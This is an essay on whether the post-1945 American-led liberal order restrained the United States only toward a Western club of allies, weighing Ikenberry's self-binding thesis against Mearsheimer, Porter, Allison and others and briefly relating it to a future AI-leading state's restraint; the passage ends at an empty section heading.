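# The Postwar Liberal Order as a Western Club, and What It Suggests About an AI Leader's Restraint

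## The postwar order and the claim that America bound itself

The postwar liberal order is the group of institutions, alliances and trade rules that the United States and its partners built after the Second World War, mostly between 1944 and 1951, to govern dealings among member states. In *After Victory*, one of the best-known accounts of how the order worked, the Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) argues that the United States, at the peak of its power, put limits on itself as well as on others, and that weaker states accepted American leadership largely because of those limits. His critics reply that the limits protected Western Europe, Japan and a few others, and that the United States showed less restraint towards governments elsewhere.

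### American power in 1945 and the institutions that followed

By 1945, fighting and occupation had wrecked the economies of Europe and Japan, while American industry had grown to supply the war. In a February 1948 memorandum, George Kennan, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, estimated that the United States had about 50 per cent of the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its population. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) quotes the memorandum, in which Kennan also said the task was to find relationships that would let Americans keep "this position of disparity". The United States, which dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, was also the only country that had them until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

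American officials used this position to found many institutions. The United Nations, founded in 1945, gave its members a common forum and five of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) a veto in its Security Council. The International Monetary Fund, or IMF, lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and in its first decades it also oversaw a system of fixed exchange rates. The World Bank lends for reconstruction and development. Delegates agreed on the Fund and the Bank at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944, so the two are known as the Bretton Woods institutions. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT, a 1947 treaty, cut tariffs and promised not to discriminate among one another's goods. The Marshall Plan, which began in 1948, provided about 13 billion dollars in American aid over four years to rebuild Western Europe.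 In 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European states formed the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, or NATO, and promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A security treaty with Japan followed in 1951, along with other pacts in Asia.

Ikenberry describes two aims behind this work. The older, economic aim was to keep markets and raw materials in Europe and Asia open. During the 1930s Germany, Japan and Britain had each organised trade into a more or less closed bloc, and American officials held the blocs partly responsible for the war. The second aim was containment, the policy of stopping the spread of Soviet power and communism, which took shape as relations with Moscow worsened. By the late 1940s the two aims had merged, since a prosperous and open Western Europe and Japan looked like the best protection against communist parties coming to power there.

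### The bargain between a victor and weaker states

Ikenberry tries to explain why strong and weak states both wanted these institutions. Their reasons are not obvious, because a state with overwhelming power has little need of rules that limit it, and a weak state risks a good deal by tying itself to a strong one.

He begins by arguing that a great war destroys the old rules and leaves the winner with a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the other states, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

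The last course makes sense because a victor's advantage fades as defeated countries rebuild and allies recover. A victor that uses its strength to force good terms from others has to keep winning, and each year it may have less power to do so. If it writes favourable rules while it is strong and gets others to commit to them, the rules can keep serving it after its lead has shrunk. *After Victory* presents this as a trade of short-term gains for longer-term ones. *Liberal Leviathan* (Ikenberry, 2011) is more explicit about decline, arguing that a leading state has more reason to bargain over rules when it sees its position waning.

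The weaker states fear both that the victor will dominate them and that it will leave. The second fear was strong in Western Europe after 1945, because the Americans had gone home after the First World War. According to the British diplomat Oliver Franks, whom Ikenberry quotes, when Secretary of State George Marshall announced the offer of aid in June 1947, British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin's first thought was that the Americans would not retreat again into their own hemisphere. Weaker states that expect the victor's power to decline also have a reason to hold out, because they may get better terms by signing later.

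So the victor has to offer to limit itself. It agrees to consult the others, to work through common rules, and to make commitments it cannot easily withdraw. In return, the others comply with an order that suits the victor and do not form a coalition against it. The victor's half of the exchange is called self-binding, which means that a powerful state accepts rules and institutions that limit how it can use its power.

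Ikenberry compares the postwar order to a constitution. In a constitutional country, the party that loses an election accepts the loss because the winner cannot use office to make it permanent. He writes that such institutions "limit the returns to power" and argues that relations among states can have this quality to varying degrees. He describes the postwar institutions as instruments of political control rather than generosity, since Washington tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as it could. He claims that this control worked because it also bound the United States to some extent.

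How far a victor will bind itself depends on the size of its lead and on what kind of states are making the settlement. A bigger lead gives the victor more to trade and gives the others more to fear. After the defeat of Napoleon in 1815, Britain had a strong position but was dealing mostly with monarchies, and a proposed general guarantee of security failed. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson was dealing mainly with democracies in the West but still failed to get a working settlement, which Ikenberry attributes to Wilson's stubbornness, a poor use of American power and conflicting interests among the allies. In 1945 the American lead was larger than the victor's lead in either earlier case, and the main partners were, or were becoming, democracies.

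### Why an institution might hold a strong state

A state strong enough to write the rules is presumably strong enough to break them. Ikenberry's answer to this problem rests partly on voice, meaning other states' chance to influence the leader's decisions before it makes them. Power in the American government is divided and open to outside influence, so a foreign official who gets nowhere with one department can try another, or Congress, or the press. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, call this arrangement "penetrated hegemony", in which one state leads but outsiders have access to its politics. In planning the postwar economy, for example, the State Department wanted something close to free trade, while the British and other Europeans feared a slump and wanted more room to regulate. Washington applied pressure, and in 1946 it made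 a loan to Britain conditional on letting holders of sterling convert it into other currencies. Even so, Ikenberry finds that Washington moved a long way from its original proposals to get agreement.

Routine cooperation also reduces mistrust. Governments that meet on a fixed schedule, plan forces together and share information surprise one another less often and have less reason to prepare for the worst. Many scholars treat international institutions as contracts, useful because they make cheating easier to detect. Ikenberry thinks this understates their importance. In his view, institutions become harder to replace as they age, because officials and governments build further commitments on the original ones and a rival arrangement would have to displace them all.

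Deudney and Ikenberry point out that NATO's members did more than promise to fight. The members also set up joint force planning and an international military command, and they tried to make the commitment hard to exit. Deudney and Ikenberry call this co-binding, where states lock one another into institutions that constrain them all. West German rearmament shows what co-binding was for. In the early 1950s the Western allies wanted German soldiers against the Soviet Union, but Germany's neighbours had good reason to dread a German army and could accept one only inside NATO, with the Americans committed to stay. Lord Ismay, the alliance's first secretary general, said its purpose was to keep the "Russians out, the Germans down, and the Americans in".

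American law still makes it hard to leave NATO formally. In a February 2026 interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, Ikenberry noted that withdrawal requires an act of Congress, but that a president can hollow the alliance out without one.

The value of a promise of restraint depends on how far other governments believe it, and Ikenberry gives several reasons why they might believe a democracy more readily. Its decisions are visible, so a change of course rarely comes without warning. The separation of powers makes it harder for one leader to turn abruptly on a partner. A free press and an opposition party steadily inform foreign governments, as well as voters, about what the government intends. An autocrat may be sincere and still have no way of showing it. Tsar Alexander I, whose foreign policy Ikenberry calls highly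 personal and eccentric, was in roughly that position in 1815.

### The Cold War and the three worlds

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, have a competing explanation for the allies' loyalty that does not depend on America binding itself. They expect weaker states to band together against whichever state threatens them most. On this view, Western Europe and Japan sided with Washington because the Soviet Union frightened them more. Robert Gilpin, a realist who stresses the role of a dominant state, also thought the Soviet threat held the capitalist democracies together. Ikenberry grants that the Cold War would have pushed these countries together anyway, which makes it hard to measure what the institutions added. He therefore relies heavily on the 1990s, when the alliances continued after the Soviet threat had ended.

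The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union that began within about two years of the end of the Second World War and lasted until the Soviet collapse in 1991. It divided Germany and Europe into east and west. In the east, the Soviet Union installed communist governments and built its own military and economic organisations. Communists also won the civil war in China in 1949.

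People came to describe this division as three worlds. The First World was the United States and the industrial democracies allied with it, among them Japan. The Second World was the Soviet Union and the other communist states. The French demographer Alfred Sauvy coined "Third World" in 1952 for the remaining countries, by analogy with the Third Estate, the commoners of France before the Revolution. Many of those countries were still colonies in 1945 and had no government of their own to represent them at a founding conference. The term was political before it came to mean "poor", and it never fitted every country. Most Latin American states had a defence treaty with the United States from 1947, yet writers usually put them in the Third World.

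### Toward whom did the restraint apply?

Ikenberry's mechanism describes relations between the United States and the states that bargained with it. His evidence comes mainly from Western Europe and Japan. In *The end of liberal international order?*, Ikenberry (2018) writes that the order was "originally not a global order". John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, calls this kind of order bounded, meaning it leaves out at least one great power.

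Some revisionists go further and deny that America restrained itself even toward its allies. Chalmers Johnson, an American political scientist, thought the American empire was as coercive as the Soviet one. A narrower criticism is that even if Ikenberry is right about Europe, the restraint may not have extended to other countries. A government can keep its promises to partners who have a voice in its decisions while overthrowing governments that have none, or cutting them off from trade. Ikenberry's mechanism does not rule this out, because a victor bargains with states whose cooperation it needs, and its promises are most believable where institutions already connect the two sides.

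The club is the United States together with the states that had both its security guarantee and a real voice in its institutions. Outsiders are states that lacked one or both, whether rivals, neutrals or clients. A country could belong to the United Nations, and even be an American ally, and still be an outsider. The circle of restraint consists of the states toward which a leading power accepts limits on what it may do, and it can be wider or narrower than the club. The revisionist question is which states were inside that circle after 1945.

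The question now also matters to people who expect artificial intelligence to make the distribution of power lopsided again. *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that AI far beyond human ability will bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats the period when only the United States or only China has it as a distinct phase. An AI leader, meaning a state whose lead in advanced AI gives it large power over others, would face something like the choice the victor faced in 1945, and other governments would have the same reasons to be afraid. Some writers on AI policy already cite the Marshall Plan as a precedent for a leader that shares its gains in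 return for cooperation.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other nations' survival. They are not certain that AI will give any state the power to impose its will on all others, but they argue that rivals might fear this enough to start a preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, similarly urges Washington to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others do not expect to be subjugated. The years after 1945 are an encouraging precedent for such promises, because the United States persuaded many weaker states to trust it when it had half the world's wealth and, for a time, the only atomic bombs. But Patell and Guest are concerned with reassuring adversaries, and the former enemies that came to trust the United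 States, West Germany and Japan, did so after defeat and under American occupation.

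## What it means to call the order bounded

Nearly everyone who studies the postwar order agrees that it had outsiders, but they disagree about who the outsiders were and what their exclusion means for Ikenberry's theory. The word "bounded" comes from Mearsheimer's *Bound to Fail* (2019), which argues that the liberal order the United States led after the Cold War had flaws that were certain to bring it down. To make that case, Mearsheimer had to show that the Cold War order was of a different kind, so he drew up a set of distinctions.

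### How Mearsheimer sorts orders

Mearsheimer defines the institutions that make up an order as rules that great powers write and then follow because doing so serves their interests. He expects a great power to ignore or rewrite a rule that conflicts with a vital interest. This definition leaves little room for self-binding, since a rule doesn't bind a state that can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient. People who think institutions matter more than he does can still use his classification.

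He calls an order international if every great power belongs to it, and bounded if at least one stays outside. Smaller states don't affect the label, so an order with a hundred members is still bounded if one great power is missing. International orders let rival great powers cooperate where their interests overlap, while bounded orders mostly help a great power compete by organising its own side against another. Members of a bounded order can cooperate very closely, and the leader may coerce them into it, because quarrels within the bloc make it less able to compete.

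In Mearsheimer's account, the purpose of an order depends on how many great powers there are. When there are two or more, each must put its own security first, so the orders they build are realist whatever their leaders believe. A great power can give much weight to other goals only under unipolarity, when it is the only one. If it holds a universal creed, such as liberalism or communism, it will try to remake other countries in its image, which makes its order ideological. If it has no such creed, it will mostly leave other countries' politics alone, and Mearsheimer calls its order agnostic. So by his definitions a liberal order could not have existed during the Cold War, however liberal its members were. Much of the argument over whether the Western order "was liberal" depends on this choice of definition.

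Finally, orders are thick or thin. A thick order has institutions that strongly shape what members do in both economic and military affairs. A thin order has such institutions in only one field, or has weak ones in both. Ikenberry instead uses "thick" and "thin" to describe how ambitious the members' shared purposes are.

### The three orders of the Cold War

During the Cold War, Mearsheimer counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers, and he finds three orders. The superpowers shared a thin international order that included the United Nations and arms control agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers' rivalry kept the UN Security Council from doing much about anything that divided them. East and West traded little, so they had little need of joint economic institutions.

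Each superpower also ran its own thick bounded order. The Soviet one rested on the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance, and Comecon, an economic body for communist states. The Western one included NATO, the IMF, the World Bank, GATT, and CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to communist countries.

Mearsheimer calls the Western order realist, even though democracies led it and its rules favoured open trade, because of what Washington did when its liberal and strategic aims conflicted. American officials preferred democracies as partners, but they took Portugal into NATO under a dictatorship and kept Greece and Turkey in after military coups. They favoured open trade among members, but they tolerated European arrangements that discriminated against American goods, because a stronger Western Europe helped to contain the Soviet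 Union.

These cases show which aim American leaders would give up last, but liberal ideas may still have had an effect when nothing forced a choice. In *The Liberal Order Is More Than a Myth*, Lissner and Rapp-Hooper (2018) accept that the rivalry grew out of the distribution of power, but argue that liberal internationalism still guided how Washington approached institutions and organised cooperation within its bloc. Christopher Layne, himself a realist, goes further in a roundtable on another of Mearsheimer's books, published by the international security forum ISSF. He thinks liberal hegemony has been America's main strategic goal for over a century, and that American liberalism helped cause the Cold War by leading officials to overestimate the Soviet threat. If he is right, ideology helped determine which countries ended up outside the order.

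The label made little practical difference to a small ally in 1955, because a leader that consults its allies to win a contest is still consulting them. It would matter only once the contest ended, when a realist would expect the leader to consult them less.

The superpowers also showed restraint toward each other. *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (Allison, 2018) describes three limits they observed. Neither side used nuclear weapons, openly killed the other's troops or sent forces into a sphere of influence that it recognised as the other's. Fear of nuclear war upheld these limits, so American restraint extended beyond the club to its main enemy, even though the Soviet Union had no voice in Washington. The outsiders with the weakest protection were those that had no such voice and no means of hitting back.

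### Other ways to draw the boundary

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations who writes about world order from outside the West, focuses less on great powers than on how much of humanity the order reached. He points out that the Soviet bloc, China, India, Indonesia and much of the Third World were outside it during the Cold War. China, India, the Soviet Union and Indonesia alone held more than two-fifths of the world's people in 1950. He sees the order as a limited one, made up mainly of the United States, Britain, Western Europe and Australasia, and hardly benign for many developing countries.

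The two men measure different things, so they can disagree about the same institution. The United Nations of 1945 was international by Mearsheimer's test, since both superpowers had joined. It was much narrower by a count of peoples, because most of Africa and much of Asia lived under colonial rule and had no governments to send delegates. The IMF, by contrast, was bounded in Mearsheimer's sense for the whole Cold War, because the Soviet Union sent a delegation to Bretton Woods but then declined to join. Yet dozens of newly independent countries became members, so the Fund was wide by the late 1960s if one counts peoples, although a seat gave a poor country little influence over it.

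The better count depends on the question. Mearsheimer wants to know how great powers will compete and cooperate, so he can leave out Indonesia, but a government in Jakarta wondering what it had to fear from Washington would need a count that included Indonesia.

Glaser (2019) uses much the same criterion as Mearsheimer. He calls the liberal order a "partial order" because it did not include the Soviet Union during the Cold War and does not fully include China or Russia today. He criticizes scholarship on the liberal order, which focuses on how members treat one another, because he thinks older theories about power and threat already explain most of its findings.

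*Misreading the “Liberal Order”*, by the University of Chicago political scientist Staniland, describes an order that varied by degree, deep around the north Atlantic and shallow almost everywhere else. In Asia, the United States sometimes promoted democracy once an authoritarian government had begun to weaken, but it also cooperated for years with dictators such as Suharto in Indonesia and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. India and Pakistan were never part of the core. China partly joined the economic side of the order, and from the 1970s it cooperated with Washington on security case by case. In the Middle East, liberal institutions had little influence, and the United States did not decide until the 1970s that it was prepared to use force to defend the region. For Africa, Staniland mentions Western involvement in civil wars, support for authoritarian governments and demands for economic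 liberalisation that often did harm.

This makes the line between members and outsiders harder to draw. The Philippines under Marcos had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted American bases, but Filipinos had little protection from the ruler Washington supported. A state could be inside the order for one purpose and outside it for another, and an alliance that restrained Washington's treatment of a government did not necessarily help the people that government ruled.

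Porter (2018), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, focuses more on conduct than on membership. He argues that the United States "did not bind itself with the rules of the system" and broke or stretched them when it needed to. Much of his evidence concerns outsiders, including a long list of governments that Washington overthrew or tried to overthrow. He also quotes Robert Cooper, a British diplomat who advised Tony Blair and openly defended the double standard. Cooper thought the most advanced states should deal with one another through law and open cooperation, but that elsewhere "one must use the laws of the jungle". He was recommending a bounded order, whereas most defenders of the liberal order prefer to treat such lawless conduct as an exception.

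Porter also denies that restraint was reliable inside the club. His main example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The American Sixth Fleet harassed British ships, fouling their radar and sonar and shining searchlights on them at night. With the pound and Britain's oil supplies under pressure, President Dwight Eisenhower refused loans until Britain agreed to a ceasefire. Allison also cites Suez, alongside the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, as proof that each superpower kept order in its own bloc.

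The comparison with Hungary goes too far. Soviet troops killed thousands of Hungarians and replaced their government, while the United States withheld money from an ally that had started a war without telling Washington. Suez does show that an ally with a voice in Washington still had no veto over American policy, and that the United States would use an ally's financial weakness against it. Suez is also awkward for critics, because American pressure on two members of the club helped Egypt, an outsider.

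In his reply to reviews of his later book in *Roundtable 13-7* (Craig, Drieschova and colleagues, 2021), Porter turns his objection into a point of logic, arguing that institutions cannot have been both tools of American power and checks on it. He borrows examples from Randall Schweller, another realist. Washington abandoned the International Trade Organization, which its own negotiators had helped to design. It adopted "flexible response", a plan to answer a Soviet attack with less than all-out nuclear war, though many Europeans feared the plan would make a war on their soil more likely. In 1971 it ended the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates by refusing to exchange dollars for gold.

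Schweller's examples are better than the logic, because an arrangement can serve the party that designed it and still constrain that party. A lease, for instance, serves the landlord who drafts it but prevents the landlord from evicting a tenant at will. *After Victory* describes the postwar institutions similarly, as instruments that locked others in and also set some limits on the United States. The disagreement is therefore about how much those limits held. Schweller's cases show that Washington could escape them when it badly wanted to, but not how often it complied. William Wohlforth, a realist who broadly sympathises with Porter, makes a related complaint in the same roundtable, that one cannot draw up a balance by looking only at the downsides. He also asks why the United States bothered to build so many institutions if they did so little.

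Allison answers Wohlforth's question more simply, arguing that Washington built them to beat the Soviet Union. He says fear led a country that had long avoided alliances to reshape half the world, and that building an order was never the main purpose. American strategists brought in Western Europe and Japan because they saw them as centres of economic and strategic weight. "Had there been no Soviet threat", he writes, there would have been no Marshall Plan and no NATO. On this view, countries got favourable treatment because they were useful against Moscow, and shared values came second. That would explain why Salazar's Portugal, whose Azores islands had valuable air bases, was in NATO while democratic India was not, although India also chose to stay out of alliances.

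### What the order's defenders concede

Liberal scholars acknowledge that the early order was narrow. Ikenberry calls it "primarily an Atlantic regional community" and writes that its special relationship among democorацies at first covered essentially only Western Europe and Japan. He adds that most of the core agreements on trade and money came out of talks between the United States and Britain. He describes the United States as a provider of public goods, "or at least 'club goods'". A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, while a club good benefits members and can leave others out. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist and one of the order's best-known champions, wrote in 2017 that it was largely limited to like-minded states around the Atlantic and that its effects on non-members were not always benign.

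They do resist the idea that Washington wanted a narrow order from the start. Mazarr (2018), in *The Real History of the Liberal Order*, a reply to Allison, notes that Roosevelt was discussing what became the United Nations with Winston Churchill by 1941 and that the Bretton Woods conference met in 1944, before American officials had concluded that relations with Moscow would break down. Drawing on the work of Stewart Patrick, an expert on international institutions, Mazarr says the United States turned to protecting a narrower "Free World" only after it had lost hope of including the Soviet Union. He also quotes NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that set out Truman's Cold War strategy, as saying that the lack of order among nations would be a growing problem "even if there were no Soviet Union".

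The dates are evidence against Allison in the case of the IMF, the World Bank and the United Nations, but less so in the case of the Marshall Plan and NATO, which came later and did much more to tie the United States to Europe. Early planning also does not prove liberal intentions. A guest on The International Security Podcast who had studied Roosevelt's wartime policy argued that the president regarded the Atlantic Charter, the 1941 statement of principles he issued with Churchill, largely as propaganda to cheer up the British. On this reading, his main aim was to reach an understanding with the Soviet Union and run the world with it. That arrangement would have been an international order in Mearsheimer's sense, though a rather illiberal one.

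Lissner and Rapp-Hooper put more weight on what happened afterwards. They see a largely Western project that spread into Asia, Africa and Latin America after decolonisation, and whose claim to be universal dates only from the 1990s, once its competitors had gone. They also admit that the United States reserved the right to break the rules occasionally. Replying to them and to Mazarr in *The Truth About the Liberal Order*, Allison grants that the liberal order helps explain American engagement abroad, but he still considers it secondary to defeating the Soviet Union.

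After these concessions, little dispute remains over whether the order was bounded. But the word usually implies a further claim, and critics often shift between three such claims without distinguishing them. The first is that self-binding worked only toward certain kinds of states. The second is that outsiders bore the burden of the restraint that insiders enjoyed. The third is that rivalry with the Soviet Union, more than any institution, made America treat its allies well. Each claim needs different evidence, and some weaken Ikenberry's argument more than others.

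### Restraint with a limited scope

Ikenberry himself makes a similar claim about scope. *After Victory* sets out to explain why order among the industrial democracies has been so stable, and Ikenberry expects institutions to bind most tightly among those states. His theory does not predict that the United States would restrain itself toward Guatemala.

Evidence for the claim would come from disputes in which the same American leaders faced an insider and an outsider at about the same time. Eisenhower's first term has a rough example. In 1953 Britain and the United States backed the overthrow of Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, who had nationalised a British-owned oil company. Three years later Eisenhower forced Britain to stop a war. He coerced both countries, but Britain kept its alliance and its parliamentary system, and it got its loans once it had complied. This contrast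 fits the claim, but one pair proves little, and the two countries differed in power as well as in membership. A large number of such pairs would be hard to dismiss.

The Iranian case also bears on which condition matters. Porter describes Mossadegh as committed to secular democracy, but that did not protect him. Portugal was a dictatorship and a founding member of NATO. If Washington treated Portugal about as carefully as it treated Norway, then membership or military usefulness protected a government more than elections did, and Ikenberry's emphasis on democracy would need revising. Evidence that Washington showed equal restraint toward comparable states inside and outside the order would count against the claim that the order was bounded at all.

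If the claim holds, Ikenberry's theory survives with a narrower scope, but the postwar order no longer serves as proof that a dominant state will restrain itself toward the world in general. Ikenberry does look beyond the members in one passage of *After Victory*, where he argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. On this account, a rival could draw some reassurance from the restraint that members practised toward one another, though such reassurance is not the same as a promise.

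### Restraint at outsiders' expense

The fact that outsiders were worse off is easy to confuse with the claim that Western Europe's good treatment depended on their being treated badly. A country that got no Marshall aid missed a benefit, and a country where the United States supported a coup suffered a harm, but neither case shows that Washington could not have treated its allies as well as it did without treating someone else badly.

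The coup against Mossadegh is one plausible case. Britain had wanted him gone, so the coup served an ally's interest while harming an outsider, though American officials also feared that communists would gain in Iran. Another is France's war in Indochina. The United States paid much of the cost in the early 1950s, partly because it wanted French consent to German rearmament. The truce between the superpowers also harmed outsiders. As Allison notes, American leaders tolerated Soviet domination of Eastern Europe to avoid open war, and the people living under that domination suffered for it. The best evidence for any of these cases would be records of officials weighing the trade-off, such as a minute in which a State Department official argues for backing a colonial war because Paris would otherwise block a European treaty.

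The order may also have harmed outsiders less directly. Mazarr credits it with earning the United States forbearance when it failed to live up to its own ideals. Porter, his opponent, complains of the same forbearance in the roundtable, observing that the United States used napalm in Vietnam and assisted mass killing in Indonesia, yet no ally defected or cut off trade. Allies who felt safe with Washington had little reason to punish it for what it did elsewhere. If that is right, treating club members well made it easier for the United States to mistreat outsiders. One could test this by comparing allied reactions to American interventions with their reactions to similar acts by states they did not depend on.

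Even strong proof of such payments would leave Ikenberry's mechanism intact, since the members of a cartel can keep every promise to one another while their customers pay more. But such proof would undercut the description of the order as a supplier of public goods. The order would also be harder to widen, since some of the restraint among its members would have depended on outsiders bearing the cost.

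### Restraint as a product of rivalry

Only the claim about rivalry could refute Ikenberry's theory, and only in its strong form, which holds that the Soviet threat was enough by itself to explain American restraint. If that is true, the institutions made no difference to that restraint and his theory fails. Ikenberry accepts that Cold War alliance ties helped the members, including the United States, take on commitments and burdens, and that the contest between the two blocs reinforced the sense of a common project. Unlike the realists, he holds that the logic of mutual commitment came before the Cold War and was at least partly independent of it.

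Glaser comes close to this view. He argues that balance-of-threat theory, the realist account of why the allies stayed loyal, explains NATO's Cold War cohesion very well, and that the idea of a liberal order adds little.

The timing of American generosity gives him some support. Britain made sterling convertible in the summer of 1947, as the terms of its American loan required, but lost dollars so fast that it suspended convertibility within weeks. By then relations with Moscow had soured, and Washington tolerated the suspension and followed it with Marshall aid, most of it in grants. American officials had also learned how weak Europe's economies were, so the Soviet threat may not be the whole reason for the softer terms. But a purely institutional account doesn't easily explain why the terms softened when they did.

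If rivalry caused the restraint, restraint should also have risen and fallen with the threat. The record is mixed. Washington broke the link between the dollar and gold in 1971, while tension with Moscow and Beijing was easing, which fits. But it began pressing flexible response on its allies in the early 1960s, around the time of the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, when it presumably needed them most.

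The best-known test came when the Soviet threat disappeared. Many realists expected the alliances to weaken after 1991, but Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, credits their survival to the binding character of the institutions. *After Victory* reports two realist replies, that American power was too great for anyone to balance against and that Washington used its resources to buy off and reassure its allies. The test also has a gap. An alliance's survival shows that its members wanted to stay, but not that its leader was behaving with restraint, since a weaker state may stay with an overbearing protector if it has no better one. Ikenberry later wrote that American power was less constrained once the Soviet Union had gone, and that people began to ask what would restrain it. They would have had less reason to ask if institutions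 alone had been restraining American power.

The 1990s cannot settle the question, because old institutions and American predominance were both present and either could explain what allies did. A better comparison would hold the threat roughly constant and vary the institutions, and Asia comes closer to providing one. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also faced communist powers and depended on American protection, but, as Staniland points out, they never belonged to a broad pact like NATO. If the United States was as restrained with them as with its European allies, the rivalry was probably enough to restrain it. If it dictated more and consulted less in Asia, NATO added restraint that fear of the Soviet Union alone could not produce, unless Washington treated Europeans differently because it needed or respected them more.

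## Which states belonged to which institutions

In its simplest form, the claim that the postwar order was a Western club means that its institutions included the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Japan, Australasia and few other countries. This is nearly true of NATO and the Marshall Plan, but the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank and GATT all had both communist and poor members within a few years of their founding. The table covers the years up to 1989.

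| Institution | Founding members | Notable absentees at the start | Later entries and exits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (1945) | 51, including the Soviet Union, China, India and 20 Latin American states | Germany, Japan, Italy, Spain, Switzerland; most of Africa and South-East Asia | Sixteen states entered in 1955, Japan in 1956, 17 mostly African states in 1960, both Germanies in 1973; Beijing replaced Taipei in 1971 | One each in the General Assembly; five permanent members have a veto in the Security Council |
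| IMF and World Bank (1945) | 40 in the IMF by the end of 1946 | Soviet Union, Argentina, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland; Germany, Japan and Italy | West Germany and Japan entered in 1952, Romania in 1972, Hungary in 1982; Poland left the IMF in 1950 and returned in 1986, Czechoslovakia left in 1954, Cuba in 1964; Beijing replaced Taipei in 1980 | Weighted by financial contribution |
| GATT (1947) | 23, including Brazil, Burma, Ceylon, India and Pakistan | Soviet Union, Germany, Japan, Mexico, Argentina | West Germany entered in 1951, Japan in 1955, Yugoslavia in 1966, Poland in 1967; Taipei withdrew for China in 1950 | One each, though members usually decided by consensus |
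| Marshall Plan (1948) | 16 European states and the western zones of Germany | Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, Finland, Spain | West Germany took its own seat in 1949 | Europeans recommended by consensus how to divide the aid; Washington controlled the money |
| NATO (1949) | 12: the United States, Canada and ten European states | West Germany, Greece, Turkey, Spain, Sweden, Ireland | Greece and Turkey entered in 1952, West Germany in 1955, Spain in 1982 | Consensus |

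A country's absence from an institution is weak evidence, by itself, of how Washington regarded that country. New Zealand stayed out of the IMF until 1961 and Switzerland until 1992, though neither had much to fear from the United States. To interpret an absence, one has to know who decided the country would stay out, and why.

A list of states also leaves out the colonies. The United Nations later estimated that about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in them in 1945. Only four African countries (Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa) sent delegations to Bretton Woods. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), a government that signed accepted the terms for its colonies as well as for itself, so Belgium committed the Congo and Britain committed Nigeria. GATT's founders included Southern Rhodesia, where a small white minority elected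 the government.

### The Soviet Union and the Marshall offer

American planners meant the IMF to include the Soviet Union. Harry Dexter White, the Treasury official who drafted the American plan, wrote in 1942 that excluding Russia "would be an egregious error". *Becoming a Universal Institution*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, describes several months of talks in early 1944 in which White's team tried to persuade Soviet experts that their country should join. At Bretton Woods the Soviet Union received the third-largest quota, $1.2 billion. A member's quota is the sum it contributes, and it also determines how much the member can borrow and how many votes it has. Mikhail Stepanov, who led the Soviet delegation, seconded the motion to adopt the agreement and signed it, subject to approval in Moscow.

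That approval never came, although Stalin's experts advised it. *The Economic Roots of the Cold War* (Minkova, 2018) uses Soviet foreign ministry files to show how late the decision was. In November 1945 a government commission recommended joining before the deadline of 31 December, after which the Fund could set new terms of entry. On 29 December the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the American ambassador that the Soviet government could not sign for the time being and wanted to study the matter further. *The Soviet Union and the Bretton Woods Conference* (Pechatnov, 2017) also finds that the experts consistently favoured membership and that the Kremlin overruled them for Cold War reasons.

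According to the Fund's history, Stalin stayed out because he did not want to disclose basic facts about the Soviet economy and expected the United States and its West European allies to dominate the organisation. Minkova suspects that he was also holding back his signature to get a loan. Moscow had asked Washington for six billion dollars in January 1945 and still had no agreement at the end of the year. She concedes that nobody has proved this, and Russian archivists decide which files researchers may see. But instructions that Soviet officials drafted in May 1946 support her, because they allowed a delegation to announce that the Soviet Union was ready to join if Washington agreed to the loan and to a settlement of accounts for wartime supplies.

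The Fund kept its original terms open through 1946, largely in the hope that the Soviet Union would join. By then, the United States was insisting on discussing the loan together with a long list of other economic disputes, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union therefore refused an open invitation, though American bargaining had made it less attractive to accept. It stayed out for the next four decades for other reasons. According to the IMF, Stalin's successors had little incentive to apply, and the United States would have blocked them if they had.

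The Marshall Plan's membership narrowed in a similar way, but much faster. Marshall's offer of June 1947 covered all of Europe, including the Soviet Union. Molotov came to Paris late that month to discuss it with the British and French foreign ministers. He wanted each country to list its own needs. Britain and France, following American wishes, wanted a joint programme, which would require governments to share information about their economies. Molotov walked out on 2 July. Czechoslovakia had accepted an invitation to the next conference, but it withdrew after Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow. Poland, which had been inclined to attend, also stayed away.

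Moscow refused Marshall aid and made the Czechoslovaks refuse it too. American officials had some part in this, because Kennan's planning staff had wanted an offer that would lead the East Europeans either to exclude themselves or to loosen their economic ties to the Soviet Union. Congress probably would not have paid for Soviet reconstruction anyway. The offer was formally open to the Soviet Union, but the people who framed it expected and mostly hoped that Moscow would refuse.

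### Departures, and China's two governments

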